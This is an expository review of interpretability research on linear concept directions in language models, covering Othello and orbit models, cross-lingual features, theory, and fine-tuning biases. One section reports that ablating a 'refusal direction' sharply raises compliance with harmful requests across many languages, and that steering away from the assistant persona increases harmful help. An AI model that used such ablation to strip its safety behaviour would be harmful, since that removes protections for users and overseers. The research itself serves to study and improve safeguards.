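These tasks depend on colour, which linear probes can't read from Othello-GPT. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so the network can learn to convert ownership to colour. Networks with better scores on the random-label test also tended to do better on these tasks. The experiments give the optimist some support, because pretraining on moves makes properties of the board easier to learn than they would be from scratch. But they also suggest that, with few examples, a network may generalise using whatever distinctions its pretraining required.

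### Orbits, and a reply

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer of 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When they fine-tuned the transformer on small tasks whose answers were linear functions of these quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

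They also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. A simple method with access to the true state recovered the law every time, so the examples contained enough information. Three commercial language models from 2025 also did poorly when given ten true values per orbit in a prompt, although the prompt didn't identify the values as forces.

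Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this failure on the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Each token began as a random vector, so the initial vectors didn't show which bins were close together. In the trained network, a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute accurate distances, and so can't compute the force.

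Liu and colleagues therefore gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up. The networks then predicted orbits better, but what they encoded depended on how many earlier positions they were given.

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

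The reason is visible in the standard approximation for a moving body,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is the position at time t and a(t) is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only the last two positions lacks nothing but the acceleration, so it has to compute that. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. The ellipse method also gave more accurate predictions, because it is less sensitive to noise.

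The reply identifies a real flaw in the orbit experiment, but it relies on probes and doesn't repeat the fine-tuning test. It shows that a transformer can encode force, but not that the model would use that encoding to generalise from new training. Its simulations were also simpler, with a single fixed strength of gravity, so the force depended only on position. The criticism doesn't apply directly to Othello or the lattice, where tokens stand for separate squares and steps rather than ranges of values on a continuous scale.

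Force and ellipse both describe the orbits correctly, just as "mine" and "black" both describe the board. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows that a design choice unrelated to either concept determined which one the network encoded more precisely. A developer could not have told which it was from good predictions alone.

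## Concepts shared across languages

The English word "small", the French "petit" and the Chinese "小" look nothing alike, so a detector for the spelling of one can't respond to the others. If something inside a language model responds to all three and has the same effect in each language, it must track something closer to their shared meaning. Translation can therefore separate a concept from its wording in ordinary text, without invented tasks like those for Othello. It also tests whether a model can easily learn to attach behaviour to a concept. If English and Korean sentences activate the same direction, training on English examples should change what the model does in Korean without any Korean examples.

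### Antonyms in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in these three languages. To compare what happened inside the model, they had to break its activations into smaller parts. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation h as

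h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each v is a fixed direction and each f is its strength. Training the autoencoder pushes most of the strengths to zero, so a few directions have to describe each input. Researchers call these directions features, and interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method with 30 million features, which imitates the output of the model's neurons.

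They labelled some groups of features as multilingual because texts in many languages activated them. Of the 27 features in these groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three. Other features tracked the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. In their account, shared features for "antonym" and "small" activate shared features for "large", and the language features determine which word for "large" the model outputs.

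Edits to the original model supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not the rest of the task.

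In all three languages, the synonym edit worked only at about four times the features' natural strength, which pushed the model outside its normal range. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from the successes of a method that gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A feature that only matched translations of "small" would also pass these tests, although it would miss a paraphrase such as "not very big".

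Lindsey and colleagues also made a broader measurement, using whole paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 200 features are active in each version and 100 of them are the same, the overlap is 100/300, or 0.33. Some features respond to almost any text, so they compared this overlap with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger fraction of its features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and English or French.

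### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Grammar allows a more systematic test, because linguists have already labelled number, gender and tense in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each concept and language on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Across languages, these sets overlapped by up to 50% on the same measure, or about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

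Features were shared across languages to a similar extent in Llama 3 and Aya, even though over 90% of Llama 3's training text is English and Aya's developers built it for all 23 languages. This may overstate the sharing, because the autoencoders were also trained on mostly English text and could have missed features used only for Turkish or Finnish. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) did find many features specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers.

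When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. They also tested the model itself by changing one feature per concept while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. The change often had the intended effect, such as turning a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and rarely altered other grammatical properties. But for some concepts one feature was often not enough, the right strength for the change varied by language, and some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on Llama's text.

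### Whether Llama-2 "thinks in English"

Shared features could still be English in some sense. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 tasks with one obvious answer, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. A language model turns its last activation into a score for every token. The researchers applied the same calculation to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

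In the 80-layer model, no language stood out in the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English answer, "flower", was more probable than the Chinese one, "花", and in the last ten layers the Chinese answer overtook it. This pattern suggests that the model works out the answer in English and translates it at the end, but Wendler and colleagues preferred another explanation, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for the language. The model scores each word by the dot product of the activation and that word's output vector, which is (2, −1) for "flower" and (1, 2) for "花".

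| Layer | Activation | Score for "flower" | Score for "花" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Late | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |

The middle activation contains nothing about language, but the logit lens still scores the English word higher because that word's vector lies closer to the concept. In Llama-2, most of the middle-layer activation pointed in directions that hardly affect the word scores, so the logit lens showed only a small part of what the model had computed. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts that are biased towards English.

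Lindsey and colleagues similarly found multilingual features in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the shared features for "large" acted more directly on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which makes English the default output. They also cite work by Schut and others as evidence that models favor English representations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained on different mixtures of languages have nearly identical representations across languages, with the language-specific steps concentrated in later layers.

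Such a bias matters little for a concept like flowers, but a behaviour attached to the shared direction for politeness could follow English usage in every language.

### Moving a direction from one language to another

The strongest evidence that one adjustment can work across many languages comes from studying refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated a difference-of-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in English. Ablating this direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in other languages too. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in every language where the model normally refuses. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

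Wang and colleagues tested 14 languages, and only Yoruba was clearly short of training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the table, separation measures how distinctly harmful and harmless requests cluster in the activations, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the clusters overlap.

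| Language | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

Refusing a harmful request takes two steps. The request has to activate the refusal direction, and the direction has to produce a refusal. Adding the English direction bypasses the first step, and it turned more than half of the responses in Tajik and Bashkir into refusals. So the second step partly works in these languages, but at the first step the model hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Training that attaches a behaviour to a direction would have the same problem in any language whose sentences don't activate that direction.

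Directions from the weaker languages also transferred poorly to English. Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, but ablating the Tajik and Bashkir directions raised it to only 33% and 6%. The direction is therefore easiest to find in languages where the model already refuses reliably.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured how far such directions diverge across 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. For each language, they took Qwen3-32B's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted its average when it played various characters. The cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the English one ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. It averaged 0.846 for languages with plenty of text on the web, 0.777 for those with a moderate amount and 0.577 for those with little. Measurement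 noise explains only a small part of Swahili's low similarity to English. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs 0.886, so noise alone would lower the similarity between the two languages to about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

The English direction steered the model almost as well as each language's own direction. Yoo and colleagues tested both in nine languages, on harmful requests that included instructions to play a villainous character. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering away from it raised the rate, and each language's own direction raised it by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one did. Most of the steering effect therefore seems to come from the component that the languages share.

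The assistant direction transferred across languages better than a threshold did. One safety method changes an activation only when it falls below a threshold along this direction. When the threshold was calibrated on English, the model's normal state fell below it in all 30 other languages. A developer could reuse the English direction in Swahili but would have to recalibrate the threshold.

Results for other concepts are similarly uneven. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extracted a vector for "antonym" from English prompts and used it to make a model produce Spanish antonyms, though less reliably than in the original setting. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), applying directions from one language to another raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4% on average. In Bengali, and generally in Chinese and Italian,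 these directions worked less well than directions from the target language.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained a probe in each of 17 languages and tested it on the others. Accuracy fell as the languages became less alike in syntax (r = −0.66), but the correlation weakened to −0.47 when four languages were excluded because their probes had failed even in the language they were trained on. The effect of steering did not follow linguistic distance in this way, so how well a probe transfers between languages is a poor guide to how well steering will transfer.

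### Training in English only

The optimistic reply also requires evidence that trained behaviour transfers across languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) fine-tuned models on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a harmless continuation, to make the harmless one more likely. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for the small multilingual model mGPT, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama-3-8B. Larger models such as Llama-3-8B may have improved less because Li, Yong and Bach adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

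Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons. Each responded to toxic prompts in many languages and made related words in several languages more likely. Turning them down by hand lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training had also reduced their activity in every language. A rule against certain English words could not explain the improvement in Chinese, although it would also have fitted the training data.

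The improvement was greatest in Romance and Germanic languages, which share many spellings with English, and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. It correlated (r = 0.73) with how well mGPT's activations matched a sentence to its English translation.

Safety training does not always transfer between languages this well. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training models in English to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese. This is likely because a model can avoid toxic words by suppressing neurons that promote them, but must recognise harm in the user's language before it can refuse a request. Training to reduce toxicity also makes certain words less likely without making the model choose actions that keep a conversation civil, so it does not give the model a goal.

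Two other studies report that the results of training on English transfer to other languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) added weight changes learned from English dialogues to a Korean and a Chinese model, and the models' personalities shifted as intended. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) addressed models' tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. It trained a small network on English to convert the activation for "All flowers need water" into the one for "All X need Y", and reports that the method also works in languages missing from the training data.

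Facts transfer much less easily. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of the subjects of certain facts from a model's Persian training text but kept the English text. The model could use only a small fraction of those facts in Persian, mostly ones about subjects known worldwide. Facts about Persian culture transferred at substantially lower rates.

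Larger models may narrow some of these gaps. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* that the amount of text available in a language affected performance less in larger models, and less still when models reasoned before answering. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), twelve models' answers in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish were closer in truthfulness to their English answers than the researchers had expected. Questions about universal topics seemed easier than those that depend on time or context.

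Some concepts differ between languages, and more data would not remove those differences. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that even grammatical categories differ between languages, and that the same noun often has different genders in related languages. In moral reasoning, *MET* (2026) found that training in one language helped most in languages with similar structure or script. Training in Chinese helped little in Korean, and vice versa, although the two share a Confucian heritage. For English and Chinese, training in the same language sometimes lowered scores while training in another language raised them. The study interprets this as a sign that training in one language can reinforce cultural biases. If developers define "respectful" only through English examples, the behaviour could transfer perfectly to Korean and still be wrong by Korean standards.

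## Why training produces linear directions, and where it does not

Only some directions keep their meaning when a sentence changes language, subject or form. Researchers have proposed several theories that explain this difference by how networks train. If these theories are right, a developer should be able to use them to predict which abstract concepts have a single consistent direction, without probing for each one.

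Interest in such directions began with word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". We can therefore solve "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing woman − man + king and choosing the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of questions, and GloVe's was much lower on a larger test. The method worked for some relations and failed for others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, recount a long debate about why, and cite a 2019 analysis that linked success to how often the words occur in the training text.

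### From analogies to probes and steering

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the analogy into a definition that applies to modern language models. Such a model ends with the calculation

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation for the text x and γ(y) is the output vector of the word y. They call a concept linear if γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and all similar differences point the same way. This is the shared-subspace sense of "linear".

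The measurement sense follows in one line, because the normalising constant cancels when we compare two words:

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences are parallel, a single linear probe on the final activation predicts the choice within every pair, up to a positive factor.

Steering needs a different vector, one that changes this concept and no other. Suppose the differences between output vectors point along (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capital letters. Adding (1, 0) to the activation makes both "queen" and "King" more likely relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) raises the score for gender by 1 and leaves the score for capitals unchanged. Park and colleagues show that the two kinds of vector coincide under a suitable measure of angles, which they estimate from how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. Training doesn't fix the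 angles, since we can stretch all the output vectors along one axis and shrink the activations along it by the same factor without altering any prediction.

In Llama-2-7B, 26 of the 27 concepts tested fitted the definition, including gender, verb tense and pairs of languages. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five. The experiments also found that the vectors for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports the same pattern practically everywhere, even where it should not occur. Lee and colleagues add that random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

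### Why next-word prediction lines up the differences

Park and colleagues define linearity but don't explain why training would produce it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. In its simplified model of language, each text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next word expresses all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to someone royal, but not whether that person is male or female.

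When a text settles a concept, every word with the wrong value should have a probability of zero. The exponential formula never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. For a single concept, this part of the training loss is

L = Σ [exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)]

where Δ is the difference between the output vectors of a pair such as "queen" and "king", f₁ and f₀ are the activations for a text that settles the concept as present or absent, and the sum runs over all pairs. Gradient descent moves every Δ along the same two vectors, f₁ and f₀. The part that the pairs share therefore keeps growing, while whatever was peculiar to each pair at the start does not. Two differences that begin as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions. Once training has added (0, 10) to both, they are (1, 10) and (−1, 10), with a cosine of 0.98. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine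 tends to 1.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, average cosines were between 0.97 and 1, even when the concepts depended on each other at random. In Llama-2, matching concepts were better aligned than unrelated ones, but less closely than in the simulations. The analysis also shows that alignment can fail if training covers too few combinations of settled and open concepts. The direction for one concept can then depend on the value of another.

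Like Park and colleagues' result, this one covers only the last layer. Both also assume that the next word reveals the concept, as "queen" reveals a gender. No single word reveals whether the sentence before it was true. The one-layer model of truth provides a mechanism for truth, but not for other concepts. Linear structure is usually clearest in middle layers, which Lee and colleagues consider an open problem. They also point out that nonlinear representations are found most often in the last layer, where the theory applies.

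### One concept in two contexts

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied hidden layers instead. They used a network with no nonlinear steps, which made it simple enough to solve exactly, and followed it throughout training. Its inputs vary in two concepts, which they call shape and colour. For red inputs, the shape direction is the average activation for squares minus the average for circles. The shape direction for blue inputs is calculated the same way. The abstraction score α is the cosine between these two directions, so a score of 1 means that shape has the same direction for both colours.

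To see what lowers the score, write the average activation for shape s and colour c, each +1 or −1, as

m + s·g_S + c·g_C + sc·g_SC

Here m is the overall average, g_S is the contribution of shape, g_C that of colour, and g_SC that of their interaction, which changes sign when either concept changes. The shape direction is 2(g_S + g_SC) for red and 2(g_S − g_SC) for blue. If the contributions are perpendicular, the cosine works out as

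α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |g_SC|² / |g_S|²

So ν is the strength of the interaction relative to the concept itself, where strength means squared length.

The two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found have this form, with truth in place of shape and negation in place of colour. The polarity-sensitive direction is the interaction between truth and negation. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues measured shares of 0.38 for the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.10 for the general one. If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares give ν = 3.8 and α ≈ −0.58. The negative α is consistent with the probes' failure on negated statements at that layer.

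Yang and colleagues then asked what ν would be at the end of training. The inputs have a value νx of their own, and so do the targets, meaning the outputs the network learns to produce. In their equations, a component's strength late in training grows at a rate proportional to ab/λ, where λ is its current strength and a and b are its strengths in the inputs and the targets. Its square therefore grows in proportion to ab, and λ itself in proportion to √(ab). Dividing the result for the interaction by the result for the concept gives √(νx·νy), and so

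α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

With νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04, the square root of their product is 0.1 and α is about 0.82. It would be 0.60 for the inputs alone and 0.92 for the targets alone.

The score matters for later training because it predicts how well something learned in one context transfers to another. If a probe learns shape from red inputs alone, its error rate on blue ones is roughly

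Φ(−αd / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the blue averages, σ is the spread of the blue activations along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes that d is four times σ.

| νx (inputs) | νy (targets) | α at the end of training | Error after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 20% |
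| 25 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | −0.33 | 75% |

The formula also assumes that someone has moved the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the blue averages. This requirement can be an obstacle, as it was for the assistant direction outside English.

If a network starts from very small weights, its score α can be higher during training than at the end. While a component is weak, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ab. If νx·νy is below 1, the concept therefore grows before the interaction does, and α comes close to 1 before falling to its final value. This takes longer with smaller starting weights, so training may stop while the direction still looks perfectly consistent.

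### Depth and nonlinear steps

The targets matter more in deeper networks. With L hidden layers, the final layer's ν becomes νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1)). For νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04, going from one hidden layer to nine raises α from 0.82 to 0.91. Depth raises the score only if the targets treat the concept more consistently than the inputs do, and otherwise lowers it. Small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes broke many of the theory's assumptions but still behaved as predicted, with higher scores in deeper networks and in later layers.

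Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to their activations at each layer. For two common types of function, Yang and colleagues prove that this step can't raise a positive score and generally lowers it. The proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, but they also tested the prediction on Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B. When they removed the nonlinear function from the last block before the activations they measured, the score rose for all 18 pairs of languages they compared, using 80 word pairs for each. Probe accuracy on new words rose or stayed the same for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

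The choice of activation function also affects which data guarantee α = 1. In the linear network, perfectly consistent targets are enough for any inputs. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, they are enough only if νx is at most 1 (under some further simplifying assumptions). When the interaction completely dominates the inputs, α in the ReLU network goes to −1 even with perfectly consistent targets.

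Language models have imperfect targets, because the word that came next in the text is only one sample from many possible continuations. Yang and colleagues note that νy can then be substantial. They conjecture that functions like ReLU work well for next-word prediction because these functions depend more on structure in the inputs.

### Circles and spirals

Some concepts have a structure that no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues give the examples of days of the week and months of the year, whose representations form circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though they are neighbours. On a circle, "two days later" is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, which takes Saturday to Monday just as it takes Monday to Wednesday. Adding a fixed vector could not do this, because adding the same vector repeatedly never returns to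 the start.

GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-3 represent numbers as points on a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. A spiral combines a line, which can represent a number's size, with a circle, which can represent repeating features such as the last digit. Some small recurrent networks encode a token's position by distance from the centre instead of direction, so different positions lie on concentric shells.

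A circle is partly compatible with linearity. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that it lies in a plane, which is a linear object with two dimensions instead of one. A linear probe can read some properties from a circle but not others. Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle, so a straight line separates the weekend from the working week, but no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Although both properties are equally simple to state, a behaviour that depends on the weekend would be easy to attach to this representation, while one that depends on those three days would need further processing.

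### Relations that need frequent examples

Merullo and colleagues examined facts such as which instrument a musician plays. Here "linear" means that one matrix W and one vector b convert the activation s for the subject into the activation o for the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

For "Miles Davis plays the", this calculation should give an activation that produces "trumpet", and the same W and b should work for other musicians. Earlier work found that this worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for fewer than 30% of stars and their constellations.

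Merullo and colleagues suspected that frequency explained the gap. They estimated W and b from eight examples for each of 25 relations and measured how often editing the subject's activation changed the answer to another subject's. They also counted how often each subject and answer occurred together in the training text, searching about 2 trillion tokens for one family of models. The success rate of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with these counts, higher than with counts of the subject or the answer alone. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once a relation's average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training a relation reached the threshold.

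Frequency may not cause linearity, because models also recall frequent relations more accurately, and the study did not train models on altered text to separate the two. But inaccurate recall can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues cite relations, such as a company and its chief executive, that a model had learned well but did not represent linearly. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports a different predictor, based on applying a readout called a lens to the model's activations. In all seven models tested, it predicted which relations were linear, even after allowing for how common the answers were.

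### All features, or some

Features represented as circles or spirals refute the strong hypothesis that every feature is a direction, but not the weak hypothesis that some are. Lee and colleagues complain that defenders of the weak hypothesis can dismiss any counterexample with "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Favourable evidence is also hard to generalise from. Finding a direction for "king" and "queen" doesn't establish one for gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one setting and stating in advance how large a linear readout's error may be.

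Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features linearly, as a sum of vectors, from reading them linearly, with a weighted sum. A network can store far more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once, because their vectors can overlap slightly. But this overlap means that a linear readout for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. Garg and colleagues prove that if k features are active at a time, the number of neurons needed grows nearly with k² for a linear readout, but can grow roughly in proportion to k for a nonlinear one. Ten times as many active features would thus require nearly a hundred times as many neurons with a linear readout, instead of about ten times as many. The number of neurons needed depends much less on the total number of features, only through its logarithm.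 Networks can therefore store a vast number of abstract concepts, but linear readouts become less reliable when an input involves many of them at once.

### Which concepts should be cheap

A developer who wants to attach behaviour to a concept needs a direction that is consistent across contexts and long compared with the noise. Yang and colleagues' equations apply to both requirements. A surface cue has an advantage in consistency. If the word "movie" adds the same vector to the input wherever it occurs, its νx is zero, and in the linear network its direction stays perfectly consistent whatever the targets are. An abstract concept such as truth usually has no such vector, because inserting "not" reverses which words make a sentence true. Its direction becomes consistent only if the targets make it so.

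Training can make an abstract concept stronger than a cue that dominates the inputs, because it amplifies what helps to predict the targets. With one hidden layer, a component's final strength is proportional to √(ab), where a is its strength in the inputs and b its strength in the targets. Suppose a cue has strengths of 100 and 0.01, while a concept has strengths of 1 and 4. The concept ends up twice as strong as the cue, since √(1 × 4) is 2 and √(100 × 0.01) is 1. If the noise is the same, the concept then takes half as many examples to find. With nine hidden layers, it ends up more than 100 times as strong. This is the best theoretical support for the optimistic reply about goals, but it comes from a linear network. A transformer's layers add to a running total instead of replacing it, so a cue that later layers ignore may remain easy to read.

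Concepts should therefore be easy to learn if they are common in text, have much the same effect on the next word in every context, and vary in ways that a line can represent. Sentiment, gender and the language of a text fit this description, and some concepts that matter for a model's goals seem to as well. Lee and colleagues' survey lists reports of linear directions for truthfulness and refusal, but also for sycophancy and persuasion, so unwanted goals may be just as easy to learn.

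The hardest cases are concepts that text rarely distinguishes from a common substitute. Most true statements in the training text are also widely believed, and people would approve of most advice that serves them well. Once we know that people believe a statement, knowing whether it is true hardly helps to predict the next word. The difference between truth and popular belief therefore has little effect on the training targets, and the theory predicts a short direction for it, which would take many examples to find. A developer who wants a model to pursue truth instead of popular belief needs the direction for this difference more than a direction for truth in general.

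## Fine-tuning when a surface cue and an abstract rule both fit the data

A long, consistent direction should make a concept easy to learn, but training data often fit an easier rule as well. The third claim in the optimistic reply is that a model given new training will learn the concept rather than a surface cue that fits the data equally well. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning a model on examples that fit both rules, then evaluating it on examples where the rules give different answers.

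### Grammatical features against surface features

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks of this kind. The grammatical features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb in the "-ing" form, and the control construction. ("Sue is eager to sleep" is control because "eager" describes Sue. "Sue is likely to sleep" is not, because "likely" describes her sleeping.) The surface features are whether a sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or appears in title case.

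The table shows sentences from the task that pairs an "-ing" main verb with the word "the".

| Use | Sentence | "-ing" main verb | "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Tie-breaker | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No | 1 |
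| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

The two training sentences fit either rule. Looking for the letters "ing" doesn't help, because the second sentence contains "destroying". The test sentences also put the main verb last instead of first, so a rule based on the verb's position would fail.

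Warstadt and colleagues summarised each model's choices in a linguistic bias score, the correlation between its answers on the test sentences and the grammatical rule's labels. A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 1, one that always follows the surface feature scores −1, and one with no preference scores 0. If both labels are equally common and the model makes equally many mistakes on each, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of sentences it labels by the grammatical rule. A model that follows the rule on 80% of sentences then scores 0.6.

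In other versions of each task, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences were tie-breakers, or about 10, 30 or 100 examples. Varying this number tests how strongly a model favors the surface rule, because a weaker preference should take fewer tie-breakers to overturn.

The models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that learns to fill in hidden words. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words.

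When only one feature predicted the label, most models learned it almost perfectly. The exceptions were the features based on adjectives and the control construction, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble learning. But when both features predicted the label, the twelve smaller-scale models mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public model consistently favored the grammatical feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

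| Words of pretraining | Share of tie-breakers at which grammar took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

Some grammatical features were learnable after 1 million words of pretraining, but models began to prefer them only after somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the pretraining behind this preference teaches a model which features matter, not how to represent them. However, their test for whether a model represented a feature let fine-tuning change the weights, so models that passed after 1 million words may have learned the feature during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

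The result also depended on the surface feature. Most models relied more on grammar than on sentence length, even without tie-breakers, but relied much more on title case than on grammar. The public model was the only one that usually didn't rely on the word "the" when that word predicted every training label. In the task pairing irregular verbs with title case, the public model needed 10 tie-breakers, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

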